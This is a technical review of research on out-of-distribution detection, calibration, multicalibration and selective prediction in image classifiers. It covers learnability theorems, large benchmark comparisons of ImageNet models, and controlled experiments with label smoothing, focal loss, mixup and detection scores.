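### Learning to detect outliers that nobody has seen

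Suppose the outliers in the example came from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, instead of being spread evenly from −20 to 20. The density ratio at x = 0 would be about 0.03, and the best detector would flag this input, which it accepted in the original example. Yet the training data are the same in both cases because they contain only familiar inputs. Any learning algorithm must therefore produce the same detector for both and be wrong about x = 0 in at least one of them, however many familiar examples it is trained on.

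Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) made this kind of limit precise in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They ask whether an algorithm that sees only familiar data can approach the best achievable performance at a guaranteed rate as the data grow, for every combination of familiar and outlier distributions under consideration. They apply this standard separately to the error rate and to shift AUROC. Ordinary classification can meet such a standard whatever the distribution, but outlier detection cannot, and overlap between familiar inputs and outliers is enough to make it fail.

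Fang and colleagues prove that detection can also be impossible to learn when outliers never coincide with familiar inputs. For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without such overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Positive results need assumptions about which distributions can occur. For example, when the number of familiar distributions is finite, they give a necessary and sufficient condition for learning, with performance measured by error rate. They also conclude that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. This conclusion is of little help for detecting coyotes among dogs, because the two look similar.

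The impossibility results use a strict standard, in which one rate of improvement has to hold for every case at once. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax it to non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. They find that several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This narrows the impossibility results considerably, but the example with outliers around zero remains unlearnable because no amount of familiar data would tell the two possibilities apart.

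Batch detection partly avoids these limits because it collects the new inputs before testing for a shift. If a week of inputs contains far more values near zero than usual, a statistical test can detect the excess even if nobody predicted it, though it cannot identify the individual outliers.

### Where the properties meet

A model that outputs the true class probabilities is calibrated, because among all inputs whose most likely class has a probability of 0.7, that class is right 70 percent of the time. The model also abstains as well as any model could, because Chow's rule uses these same probabilities. A model outputs the true class probabilities when its calibration loss and grouping loss for all the classes are both zero. Even then, the probabilities do not work as a shift detector, as the shift AUROC of 0.04 shows.

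A model that outputs true class probabilities stays calibrated under covariate shift, because those probabilities remain true. A model that is merely calibrated can lose its calibration under the same kind of shift. For example, if model A's errors are all on blurred photographs and the share of blurred photographs doubles from 20 to 40 percent, its accuracy falls to 0.60 while its confidence stays at 0.80.

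Multicalibration lies between mere calibration and the true probabilities. It requires predictions to match outcomes within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. Take a model that predicts the probability p(x) of a yes-or-no outcome y, and a collection of test functions t(x) with values between −1 and 1, each of which picks out or weights some of the inputs. Its multicalibration error is

max over t of |E[(y − p(x)) × t(x)]|

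If the tests can depend only on p(x), this measures ordinary calibration. If they can also depend on the input, a test for blur would reveal model A's miscalibration, since its confidence is 0.20 too low on sharp photographs and 0.80 too high on blurred ones.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) connects multicalibration to whether a second model can predict the size of the first model's error on each input, a question that seems closer to selective prediction. The first model's probability p(x) already implies an estimate of that error, because the expected squared error is p(x)(1 − p(x)) if p(x) is correct. The second model is useful only if it predicts losses more accurately than this self-estimate, and its advantage is the reduction in the mean squared error of the predicted losses.

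For squared error, their proof rests on an identity that anyone can check by substituting y = 0 and y = 1:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p) × (1 − 2p)

The left side is the mistake in the self-estimate. A loss predictor f can reduce that mistake only if its correction, f − p(1 − p), tends to have the same sign. By the identity, the correction times (1 − 2p) is then correlated with y − p, which makes it a test function that the model fails. The argument also works backwards: given a test of this form that the model fails by an amount β, adding β times the correction to the self-estimate yields an advantage of at least β². Together these steps give

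½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

The tests here are all those built from the available loss predictors. The best advantage on the right-hand side is taken over a slightly larger class, which also includes mixtures of each loss predictor with the self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues prove the result for binary outcomes and any bounded proper loss.

Model A illustrates the connection when the outcome is whether its answer is right. It estimates its squared error as 0.16 on every photograph, but the true value is 0.04 for right answers and 0.64 for wrong ones. A loss predictor that recognizes blur predicts every value correctly and has an advantage of 0.058. If every answer instead had the same 80 percent chance of being right, no loss predictor would have an advantage, and model A would be calibrated on every subgroup.

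The connection fails at p = 0.5, where the factor (1 − 2p) is zero and the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. A model that always outputs 0.5 therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, even if every outcome is yes. For other losses the connection fails at other values of p, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses in an audit.

They tested the relation on two tables of customer records, covering credit defaults and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor. The higher a base model's calibration error in its worst subgroup, the larger the loss predictors' advantage over it. The advantage was negligible, even within subgroups, over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall. The result is a correlation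 on small tabular problems, but it agrees with the theorem.

The theorem also covers networks with a second output trained to predict the first output's loss. If that output is clearly more accurate than the self-estimate, the network contains information that its main prediction does not use. This conclusion does not follow when the loss predictor has information from outside the network. For example, a hospital may know a patient's history when the developer of its X-ray model had only images, and a model that is multicalibrated on image features may not be multicalibrated on medical histories.

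Strong enough multicalibration also guarantees a good ranking. Let y be 1 for a right answer, s the confidence score and, as before, A and A* the accepted set and the best set at coverage c. Define a test t that is 1 on inputs in A* but not A, −1 on inputs in A but not A*, and 0 elsewhere. The ranking error is E[y × t] / c. Since A already contains the inputs with the highest scores, E[s × t] cannot be positive, and therefore

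ranking error ≤ E[(y − s) × t] / c ≤ multicalibration error / c

This holds only if t is among the tests, and t depends on A*, which nobody knows in advance. Ordinary calibration uses only tests that are functions of s, so it does not correct model A's ranking error.

Rabanser and Papernot derive a similar result, in which the ranking error at every coverage c is at most the square root of twice the best loss-prediction advantage. However, their proof drops a factor of 1/c. Restoring it makes the guarantee ten times weaker at 10 percent coverage, which would matter most for high-stakes systems that answer only their highest-confidence cases.

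Their experiment is also less conclusive than they suggest. They trained a small network to predict the errors of image classifiers from the classifiers' internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew considerably during training when the classifier was an ordinary network, but stayed almost level when it was an ensemble of five. They took the level curve as a sign that the ensemble's confidence already matched its correctness. But they plotted the change in advantage since the first pass through the training data, so a level curve shows only that the advantage stayed near its starting value.

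Multicalibration also extends the protection against covariate shift. If each input x becomes w(x) times as common, the new average of y − p(x) equals the old average of w(x) × (y − p(x)). When w(x), scaled to fit between −1 and 1, is among the tests, a small multicalibration error keeps the average prediction close to the average outcome after the shift. The doubling of blurred photographs can be described by a weight of this kind. No weight can describe the arrival of coyotes in a dog-breed classifier's inputs if their original frequency was zero, so multicalibration puts no limit on the classifier's confidence there.

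## Comparisons of many trained models

A network can do well on one of the three properties and badly on the others, but in practice good training might improve all three together. To find out, researchers have measured several properties across large collections of trained models and checked whether the same models rank highest on each.

### Ranking and calibration in 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. They used maximum softmax probability as the confidence score and measured correctness AUROC, ECE with 15 bins, AURC and the share of images each model could classify while meeting a required accuracy.

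Models that rank their answers well also tend to be better calibrated, but the Spearman rank correlation is only 0.44, counting a lower ECE as better. For normally distributed measurements, this means the model with the better ranking is also better calibrated in about 65 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

Within a single family of architectures, the link can be much stronger or can reverse. The correlation is 0.74 among 33 ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, and −0.76 among 28 XCiTs, a family of image transformers. The XCiTs that order their answers best therefore tend to have the least accurate probabilities.

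Accuracy is no better as a guide, since it was almost unrelated to either property across all 523 models. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, had linked larger networks to worse calibration in 2017. The relationship with accuracy also differs between families. In the table, a positive number means the property improves as accuracy rises.

| Family | Models | Accuracy and correctness AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
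|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT (undistilled) | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

Correlations within the small families call for some caution, because two unrelated measurements of ten models will have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty by chance.

The overall correlation of 0.44 therefore depends on which models people happened to upload. A repository with more XCiTs and fewer ResNets could have given a different value. The correlation also can't be used to predict how improving a particular model's calibration would affect its ranking, because the families differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once.

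The choice of metric can change which model looks best. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). But EfficientNet-V2-XL cannot reach 95 percent accuracy however many images it declines, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95 percent at every coverage below 50 percent. The best vision transformer in the study reached 99 percent accuracy while answering 47 percent of the images.

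### Detecting unknown classes

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a companion paper by the same researchers, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on semantic shift. It took foreign classes from ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand classes, and excluded any that overlapped with a known class, such as "bear", which overlaps with "brown bear".

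The researchers then built a separate test for each model. They sorted the foreign classes by the average confidence the model gave to 150 images from each, then formed eleven groups of a thousand classes, ranging from the easiest for that model to detect to the hardest. They tested detection on other images from the same classes. At the hardest level, performance was close to chance. Every model mistook more than half of the pictures of viceroy butterflies for monarchs, which look almost the same.

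More accurate models were usually better at detecting unknown classes, with Spearman correlations between 0.60 and 0.73 at all but the two hardest levels. Models with a higher correctness AUROC were usually better too, but the correlation was only 0.4 to 0.5. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation with accuracy dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. A drop is expected in any group selected for similar accuracy, but the correlation with correctness AUROC rose to between 0.54 and 0.77. One likely reason for the rise is that a single group of vision transformers leads in ranking, calibration and shift detection.

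This is the best evidence in the two studies that the properties can improve together, but the test favours some of these models. ImageNet-21k is also a common pretraining dataset, so a network pretrained on it has probably already seen many of the "unknown" classes. That can't fully explain the transformers' lead, because some of the leading ones had no pretraining.

### Pairs of models that differ in one respect

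Both studies also compare pairs of models that differ in only one feature of their architecture or training method. These pairs are better evidence about causes than a correlation across a whole repository.

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. It improved correctness AUROC and ECE more than the other training changes that Galil and colleagues compared, even when the imitated network was much worse on both. It also gave the largest gains in detecting unknown classes on most of the harder levels.

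Pretraining on ImageNet-21k slightly improved ECE but lowered correctness AUROC in most of the comparisons. It helped more than distillation with the easiest unknown classes, but that gain is hard to interpret because the pretraining data overlap with the test data.

Monte Carlo dropout averages repeated runs of a network with random parts switched off. It lowered correctness AUROC in every network on which Galil and colleagues tried it, usually by one to two percentage points, but in the companion paper it improved the detection of unknown classes. The method also replaces maximum softmax probability with entropy. When Galil and colleagues tested entropy without the repeated runs, they got most of the improvement in detection, so entropy may also explain part of the drop in AUROC.

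Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 5,000 images, tested it on another 45,000 and found that temperature scaling improved correctness AUROC in most models, often considerably. This is more surprising, because Rabanser and Papernot saw little effect in their experiments. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also repeats the common view that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of maximum softmax probabilities unchanged. Each ImageNet prediction has 999 alternative classes, which leaves much more room for two inputs to change places in the ranking than a problem with few classes does.

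Temperature scaling tended to improve the ranking of answers in models that needed a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, and to worsen it in models that needed one above 1. It can therefore make an overconfident ImageNet classifier better calibrated but slightly worse at selective prediction. In some models it even raised ECE, because it minimizes a different loss.

### The case for a single test

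In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues objected to testing these abilities separately. They reasoned that a confidence score is meant to stop wrong answers from passing unnoticed. A classifier may be wrong because a familiar kind of image is ambiguous, because the camera blurred the image or because the image shows an unknown class. Each kind of error misleads the person relying on the answer, so a score that catches only one kind offers limited protection.

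A test of shift detection alone can reward the wrong behaviour, such as flagging a drawing of a dog that the classifier identified correctly. Jaeger and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that evaluates the classifier and its confidence score together by how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, on familiar inputs and under several kinds of shift. Maximum softmax probability proved hard to beat on this benchmark. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* still calls it a strong baseline for finding errors that more elaborate scores rarely outperform.

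A single score can hide which part of a system needs repair, although the argument is right about what a user needs. If models B and C from the earlier example each receive 100 familiar inputs and 20 from unknown classes, both give 80 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Low confidence identifies only the errors on familiar inputs for model B, and only the unknown inputs for model C. Over all 120 inputs, both models have a correctness AUROC of 0.75 and an AUGRC of 0.11. These identical scores don't show that model B needs a shift detector while model C needs a better ranking of familiar inputs.

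The result also depends on the mixture:

| Unknown inputs added to 100 familiar ones | Model B, correctness AUROC | Model C, correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

A benchmark's designers must choose the mixture, and in this example their choice determines the winner. A test that uses only the order of the scores also cannot detect bad calibration.

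Galil and colleagues reject a universal metric for a related reason. They imagine a stock-market classifier that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 0.95 confidence, and another that is right 40 percent of the time but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who can ignore low-confidence predictions would never lose money with the second classifier. The first scores better on ECE, the Brier score and AURC, while the second scores better on correctness AUROC. ECE or the Brier score would be more suitable for a weather forecaster, who must give a probability every day and cannot abstain.

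In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared uncertainty estimates from a wide range of methods on several ImageNet tasks, including abstention and shift detection. They concluded that developers should choose an estimate for the task at hand. They also found that no method achieved the intended separation, in which each of a pair of estimates responds to only one source of uncertainty.

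### Different scores for errors and for shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, later followed much of the FD-Shifts procedure but reported errors and shift separately. They ranked 22 confidence scores by AURC and AUGRC. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch by three methods and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using four datasets of small photographs and five random seeds. Six other image collections supplied the shifted inputs.

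They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how far each foreign collection lay from the training data, and grouped the collections into near, middle and far. In the tests of shift detection, they compared foreign images only with familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so catching ordinary errors couldn't improve a score's result. They then used statistical tests on the ranks to find, for each setting, the scores that they couldn't distinguish from the top-ranked one.

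| What the score must find | Leading scores, VGG-13 | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Class probabilities | Class probabilities |
| Near shift | Largest logit and energy | No single kind |
| Middle shift | Distances and angles between internal features, and energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far shift | Distances and angles between internal features | Mostly reconstruction and residual scores |

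Reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of an image's internal features a compact description fitted to the training data fails to capture. Unfamiliar images tend to fit that description badly. Class probabilities were best at finding errors in both kinds of network, but other scores were better at finding unfamiliar images. These results on real networks match what one would expect from the difference between Chow's rule and the density ratio.

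Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct their pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. When they applied a correction as a check, every leading group kept its members and some could gain new ones, so the evidence that a score belongs in a leading group is stronger than the evidence that another does not. The choice of metric mattered less in their study than in some other comparisons. When they switched to FPR95, the winner by AUGRC stayed in the leading group in 83 percent of 48 settings. Their main results include no measure of calibration.

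They also tried to use the geometry of a new network's internal features on the training data to predict which scores would suit it. Scores based on class averages do well in trained networks where the features of each class cluster tightly around their average. A predictor fitted to the VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap to the best of all 22 scores was 55 to 80 percent smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for the strongest fixed score.

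That comparison favors the predictor, because it allows eight attempts against one and assumes that someone can pick out the best of the eight. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline, the shortfall was about 36 percent smaller for near and middle shifts and 65 percent smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor. For now, a developer with a new kind of network has to test the scores on that network.

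### Calibration when the inputs change

The ECE values from the 523 classifiers were all measured on familiar images, and a model that is well calibrated on those may not be well calibrated on others. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older ImageNet models (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 97 shifted versions, 95 of them made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels.

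On ordinary photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8 percent and 0.038. The newer models were underconfident, which is unusual. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

The order reversed under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. As corruption became more severe, the newer models lost accuracy, but their ECE fell.

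Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a model is underconfident, with 86 percent accuracy and 77 percent average confidence. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 77 percent without changing its confidence, the average gap disappears, even though the confidence gives no warning of the shift. Hekler and colleagues offer the same explanation, but they also found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in newer models than in older ones, so some of the improvement is real.

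Recalibration can remove the margin that made the cancellation possible. At the two most severe levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs than without it.

Six models are too few to establish a trend between generations. The newer models differ from the older ones in pretraining and regularization as well as in architecture, and the study did not vary these one at a time. Minderer and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy and calibration improved together, while Galil and colleagues found almost no relation across 523 models. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as corruption increased, which suggests that keeping calibration steady under corruption depends on training as well as architecture.

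In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) asked whether a ranking of models by calibration still holds after a shift. They studied encoders for satellite and aerial pictures, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They reviewed 152 papers on foundation models for such pictures, and none reported a calibration metric for the model's confidence. They compared 16 encoders: eight pretrained on pictures of the earth, seven pretrained on everyday photographs and one made of random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained the same simple classifier on top of each, so that differences in the results would come from the encoders.

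On clean images from four classification datasets, the earth-observation encoders and the general ones performed almost equally, with average accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. The researchers then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

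| Ranking compared with | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with accuracy under level-3 cloud | 0.39 | 70% |
| Clean accuracy with ECE under level-3 cloud | 0.27 | 64% |
| Clean ECE with ECE under level-3 cloud | 0.07 | 54% |
| ECE under level-3 cloud with ECE under level-5 cloud | 0.72 | 86% |

The encoders' calibration ranking on clean pictures is therefore almost useless for predicting which will be best calibrated under cloud. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the clean ranking. The clean ECEs are all small, and three of the four test sets hold only about a thousand pictures, so chance could easily reorder the encoders. The rankings at the two cloud levels agree closely, which shows that the order is fairly consistent once calibration errors are large.

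Accuracy rankings did not always hold either, with a τ of only 0.05 under level-3 sensor noise. The difference between accuracy and calibration was clearer when the training data was reduced from 75 percent to 1 percent of what was available, with a τ of 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for ECE. Calibration rankings also broke down under sensor noise in five further datasets, where the task was to label every pixel.

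Nearly all the encoders became overconfident under shift, and the earth-observation encoders did so more than the general ones. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not reduce the earth-observation encoders' average ECE at level-3 cloud, which stayed at 0.40. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its parameters or functions, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

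### Abstaining from confident errors

Abstaining can limit the harm from bad calibration if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by letting each model abstain on the 10 percent of pictures it was least confident about. The benefit shrank towards zero as the pictures became more severely corrupted, and a few encoders were slightly less accurate after abstaining. They concluded that abstaining based on confidence cannot avoid confident errors.

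The measurements support a weaker claim. If accuracy is a, declining to classify one picture in ten can raise it to at most a/0.9, a gain of a/9. Cloud reduced average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34 at level 3 and 0.15 at level 5, so even a perfect ranking would have gained only a few points. They also reported excess AURC, which depends on accuracy too. The table compares it with −a × ln(a), the value for random confidence scores at the same average accuracy.

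| Cloud level | Accuracy | Largest possible gain from declining 10% | Measured excess AURC | Excess AURC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.201 | 0.285 |

The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over encoders and datasets, but measured excess AURC rises from about a quarter of the random value on clean pictures to about half at level 3 and 70 percent at level 5. Confidence becomes much less useful for ranking answers, though it still ranks them better than chance. The practical problem is still serious, because even with a perfect ranking, a model with an accuracy of 0.34 would have to decline about two thirds of the pictures to avoid all errors.

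Some confident errors came with a visible change in the embedding. Lehmann and colleagues compared the embedding of each corrupted picture with that of its clean original. Across the corruptions, for about 10 percent of the pictures, the embedding moved more than the median distance and the model gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. The share was 14 percent for the earth-observation encoders and 6 percent for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

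This suggests a shift detector based on embeddings, but the study did not test one. A satellite operator has no cloudless copy of a cloudy picture, so a detector would have to recognize an unusual embedding without a clean one for comparison. That may be hardest for the encoders in which confident errors are most common. Under corruption, the overall arrangement of embeddings changed less in the earth-observation encoders than in the general ones, and encoders whose arrangement changed less tended to have a larger share of confident errors. Panopticon, an encoder pretrained to work with many different sensors, was an exception, with a fairly stable arrangement but the smallest share of confident errors of all the encoders in the analysis.

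## Experiments that change one training or scoring method

A controlled experiment can show what a method does by changing only that method and keeping the data and architecture fixed. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested methods meant to improve calibration this way. Its 2024 extension, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu and colleagues), added methods meant to detect inputs from unknown classes. Their networks are small by today's standards, but researchers were still debating the results in 2025.

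### How the methods work

A classifier normally learns from targets of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing subtracts a small amount α from the 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the labelled one. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others, so training no longer rewards confidence above 0.91.

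Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. If a blend is 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog, its target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Training therefore penalizes confident answers on many images.

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, −ln(p), by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the labelled class. With γ = 2, the loss falls to a hundredth of its usual value for an image at p = 0.9 and to a quarter for one at p = 0.5, so training does little to raise the network's confidence on easy images. Focal loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule. In a two-class problem where the true probability is 0.8, the loss with γ = 2 is lowest at an output of 0.63. This bias towards lower confidence can offset a network's overconfidence.

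Outlier exposure adds training images that belong to none of the classes. The network learns to classify the original images as usual and to assign equal probability to every class for the added images.

Logit normalization (LogitNorm) divides the logits by their overall size before computing the training loss. Without this step, a network that already classifies an image correctly can lower its loss on that image by scaling up all the logits, which raises its confidence without changing its answer.

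ODIN changes the score without retraining the network. It divides the logits by a large temperature, often 1,000, and changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This change tends to raise that probability more for images that resemble the training data than for images that don't.

The energy score also works on an already trained network. It is ln[Σ exp(z(k))], the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits z(k), and is higher for familiar inputs. Papers usually define energy as the negative of this quantity. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the score uses information that softmax discards.

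### Effects on the ranking of errors

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. Their baseline was ordinary training with maximum softmax probability as the score. Besides the seven methods above, they tested a penalty on the size of the logits, the largest logit as a score, and ReAct, which caps unusually strong activations.

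The methods worked as intended. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut ECE from 14.98 to 5.66 percent in ResNet110 and from 8.00 to 1.35 percent in DenseNet. Zhu and colleagues also report that the detection methods were effective on unknown classes.

But almost none of the methods helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Correctness AUROC was lower than the baseline's in 59 of the 60 comparisons, which covered ten methods, three networks and two datasets. The exception was focal loss with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where the gain of half a point was about as large as the baseline's standard deviation between runs. The table gives the ResNet110 results, with AUROC in percent and AURC in thousandths.

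| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.13 | 9.52 | 84.91 | 89.05 |
| Mixup | 86.21 | 16.27 | 84.60 | 87.39 |
| Label smoothing | 81.41 | 25.89 | 82.40 | 110.60 |
| Focal loss | 90.66 | 9.89 | 84.63 | 89.70 |
| Logit-size penalty | 88.15 | 13.13 | 82.08 | 122.37 |
| LogitNorm | 88.82 | 12.57 | 79.56 | 118.00 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.02 | 10.10 | 83.81 | 103.06 |
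| ODIN | 79.45 | 20.82 | 68.95 | 167.53 |
| Energy score | 84.72 | 15.13 | 76.80 | 128.66 |
| ReAct | 79.86 | 17.67 | 74.87 | 128.02 |
| Largest logit | 85.00 | 14.93 | 77.73 | 125.38 |

Focal loss is the clearest example of a method that improves calibration with little effect on selective prediction. On CIFAR-100, it removed more than half of ResNet110's calibration error but barely changed AUROC or AURC. AURC alone can be misleading. On the same dataset, the network trained with mixup had a slightly better AURC than the baseline despite a slightly worse AUROC, because it was more accurate.

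On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC the most of the calibration methods, with drops of 8.7 to 10.4 points across the three networks. In a separate set of runs in Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper, it lowered AUROC by 6.0 to 8.9 points on the same dataset across four networks, including ConvMixer, a newer convolutional design. The standard deviation between runs was below two points, so chance can't explain the drop. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered AUROC by only 0.7 to 2.5 points for the three networks in the 2024 paper.

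AURC makes the harm on CIFAR-10 look larger than most users would find it. Label smoothing multiplied ResNet110's AURC by 2.7, but AUGRC, calculated from the same accuracies and AUROCs, rose from 0.0069 to 0.0126, a factor of 1.8. Mixup raised AURC by 71 percent and AUGRC by about 20 percent. AURC rose more in both cases because it weights confident errors heavily.

Outlier exposure did the least harm of the detection methods. Two of the three CIFAR-10 networks lost about a tenth of a point of AUROC or less, and the CIFAR-100 networks lost one to two points. ODIN, the energy score and the largest logit did far more harm. These three methods score the same answers from the same trained networks as the baseline, so accuracy is identical and the harm comes only from how they order the answers.

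On ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 70.20 percent accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 76.14 percent, and the calibration and detection methods again separated errors from correct answers less well than the baseline did. The published chart of these results doesn't give exact values, so it is hard to tell whether the losses were closer to those on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Training length also affects how well a network ranks its errors. Late in the training of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising while correctness AUROC fell. A developer who picks the final version of a network by accuracy may therefore pick one that ranks its errors worse than an earlier version did. Zhu and colleagues call this effect "reliable overfitting", and in response they developed a training method that searches for flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights change.

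### Where label smoothing loses information

A second metric in the same experiments shows where in the confidence ranking label smoothing misorders answers. It measures the share of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold set to let 95 percent of right answers pass. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, that share is 43 percent with ordinary training, 46 percent with label smoothing and 41 percent with mixup. A user who rejects only the least confident answers would therefore notice little harm from label smoothing, and might prefer mixup to ordinary training.

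Label smoothing does most of its damage among the confident answers. Taken together, the figures for AUROC and for the errors that pass imply that, with ordinary training, a random right answer scores higher than a random one of those errors roughly 80 percent of the time. With label smoothing, this falls to roughly 60 percent. The network's confidence scores still identify many doubtful answers, but they largely fail to separate right confident answers from wrong ones.

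The training targets may explain this result. Under the ordinary loss, each training step raises the labelled class's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's confidence in that class. This amount is positive whenever p is below 1, so the logit keeps rising even for easy images, and the difference between a confidence of 0.99 and one of 0.9999 reflects how easy the image was. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, label smoothing changes the amount to 0.91 − p. Confidence on easy images then settles near 0.91, because training lowers it when it goes higher. A wrong answer that also reaches this confidence is hard to distinguish from the right ones.

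Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this in ResNet110. During training with label smoothing, average confidence on correctly classified images fell, and the confidence of right and wrong answers overlapped more. The earlier paper by Zhu and colleagues also tested CS-KD, a method that penalizes a network for giving different probabilities to images of the same class. That penalty acts directly on the difference between easy and hard images, and it lowered the AUROC of all four CIFAR-10 networks by four to five points.

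Xia and colleagues explained the harm from label smoothing in 2024 by analysing how it changes the logits. Let q be the true probability that the top class is right. Averaged over the possible labels, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

α × (q − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.089 when q is 0.99 and 0.040 when q is 0.5, so it is strongest on the predictions that deserve the most confidence. Xia and colleagues recovered lost performance by normalizing the logits after training, which needs no new network. LogitNorm normalizes them during training instead, and it lowered correctness AUROC in all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons.

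The uneven push would be harmless in a network that fitted its targets perfectly. Its output for the top class would be (1 − α) × q + α/K, which strictly increases with q and so keeps predictions in the right order. The harm must therefore depend on how real networks learn from limited data, which may be why it varies so much between datasets.

### Scores that measure familiarity

Two inputs to a ten-class network show why detection scores misplace errors. Input A has logits of 10 and 9.5 for two classes and 0 for the other eight. Input B has a logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine.

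| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.62 | 0.98 | B |
| Largest logit | 10 | 6 | A |
| Energy score | 10.5 | 6.0 | A |
| Top logit minus average logit | 8.05 | 5.40 | A |

Input A strongly resembles two classes from the network's training data, so it is probably familiar, but the network's output barely separates the two. Input B has weaker evidence overall, but all of it points to one class. It therefore makes sense to trust A more when the goal is to detect shift, and B more when the goal is to avoid wrong answers.

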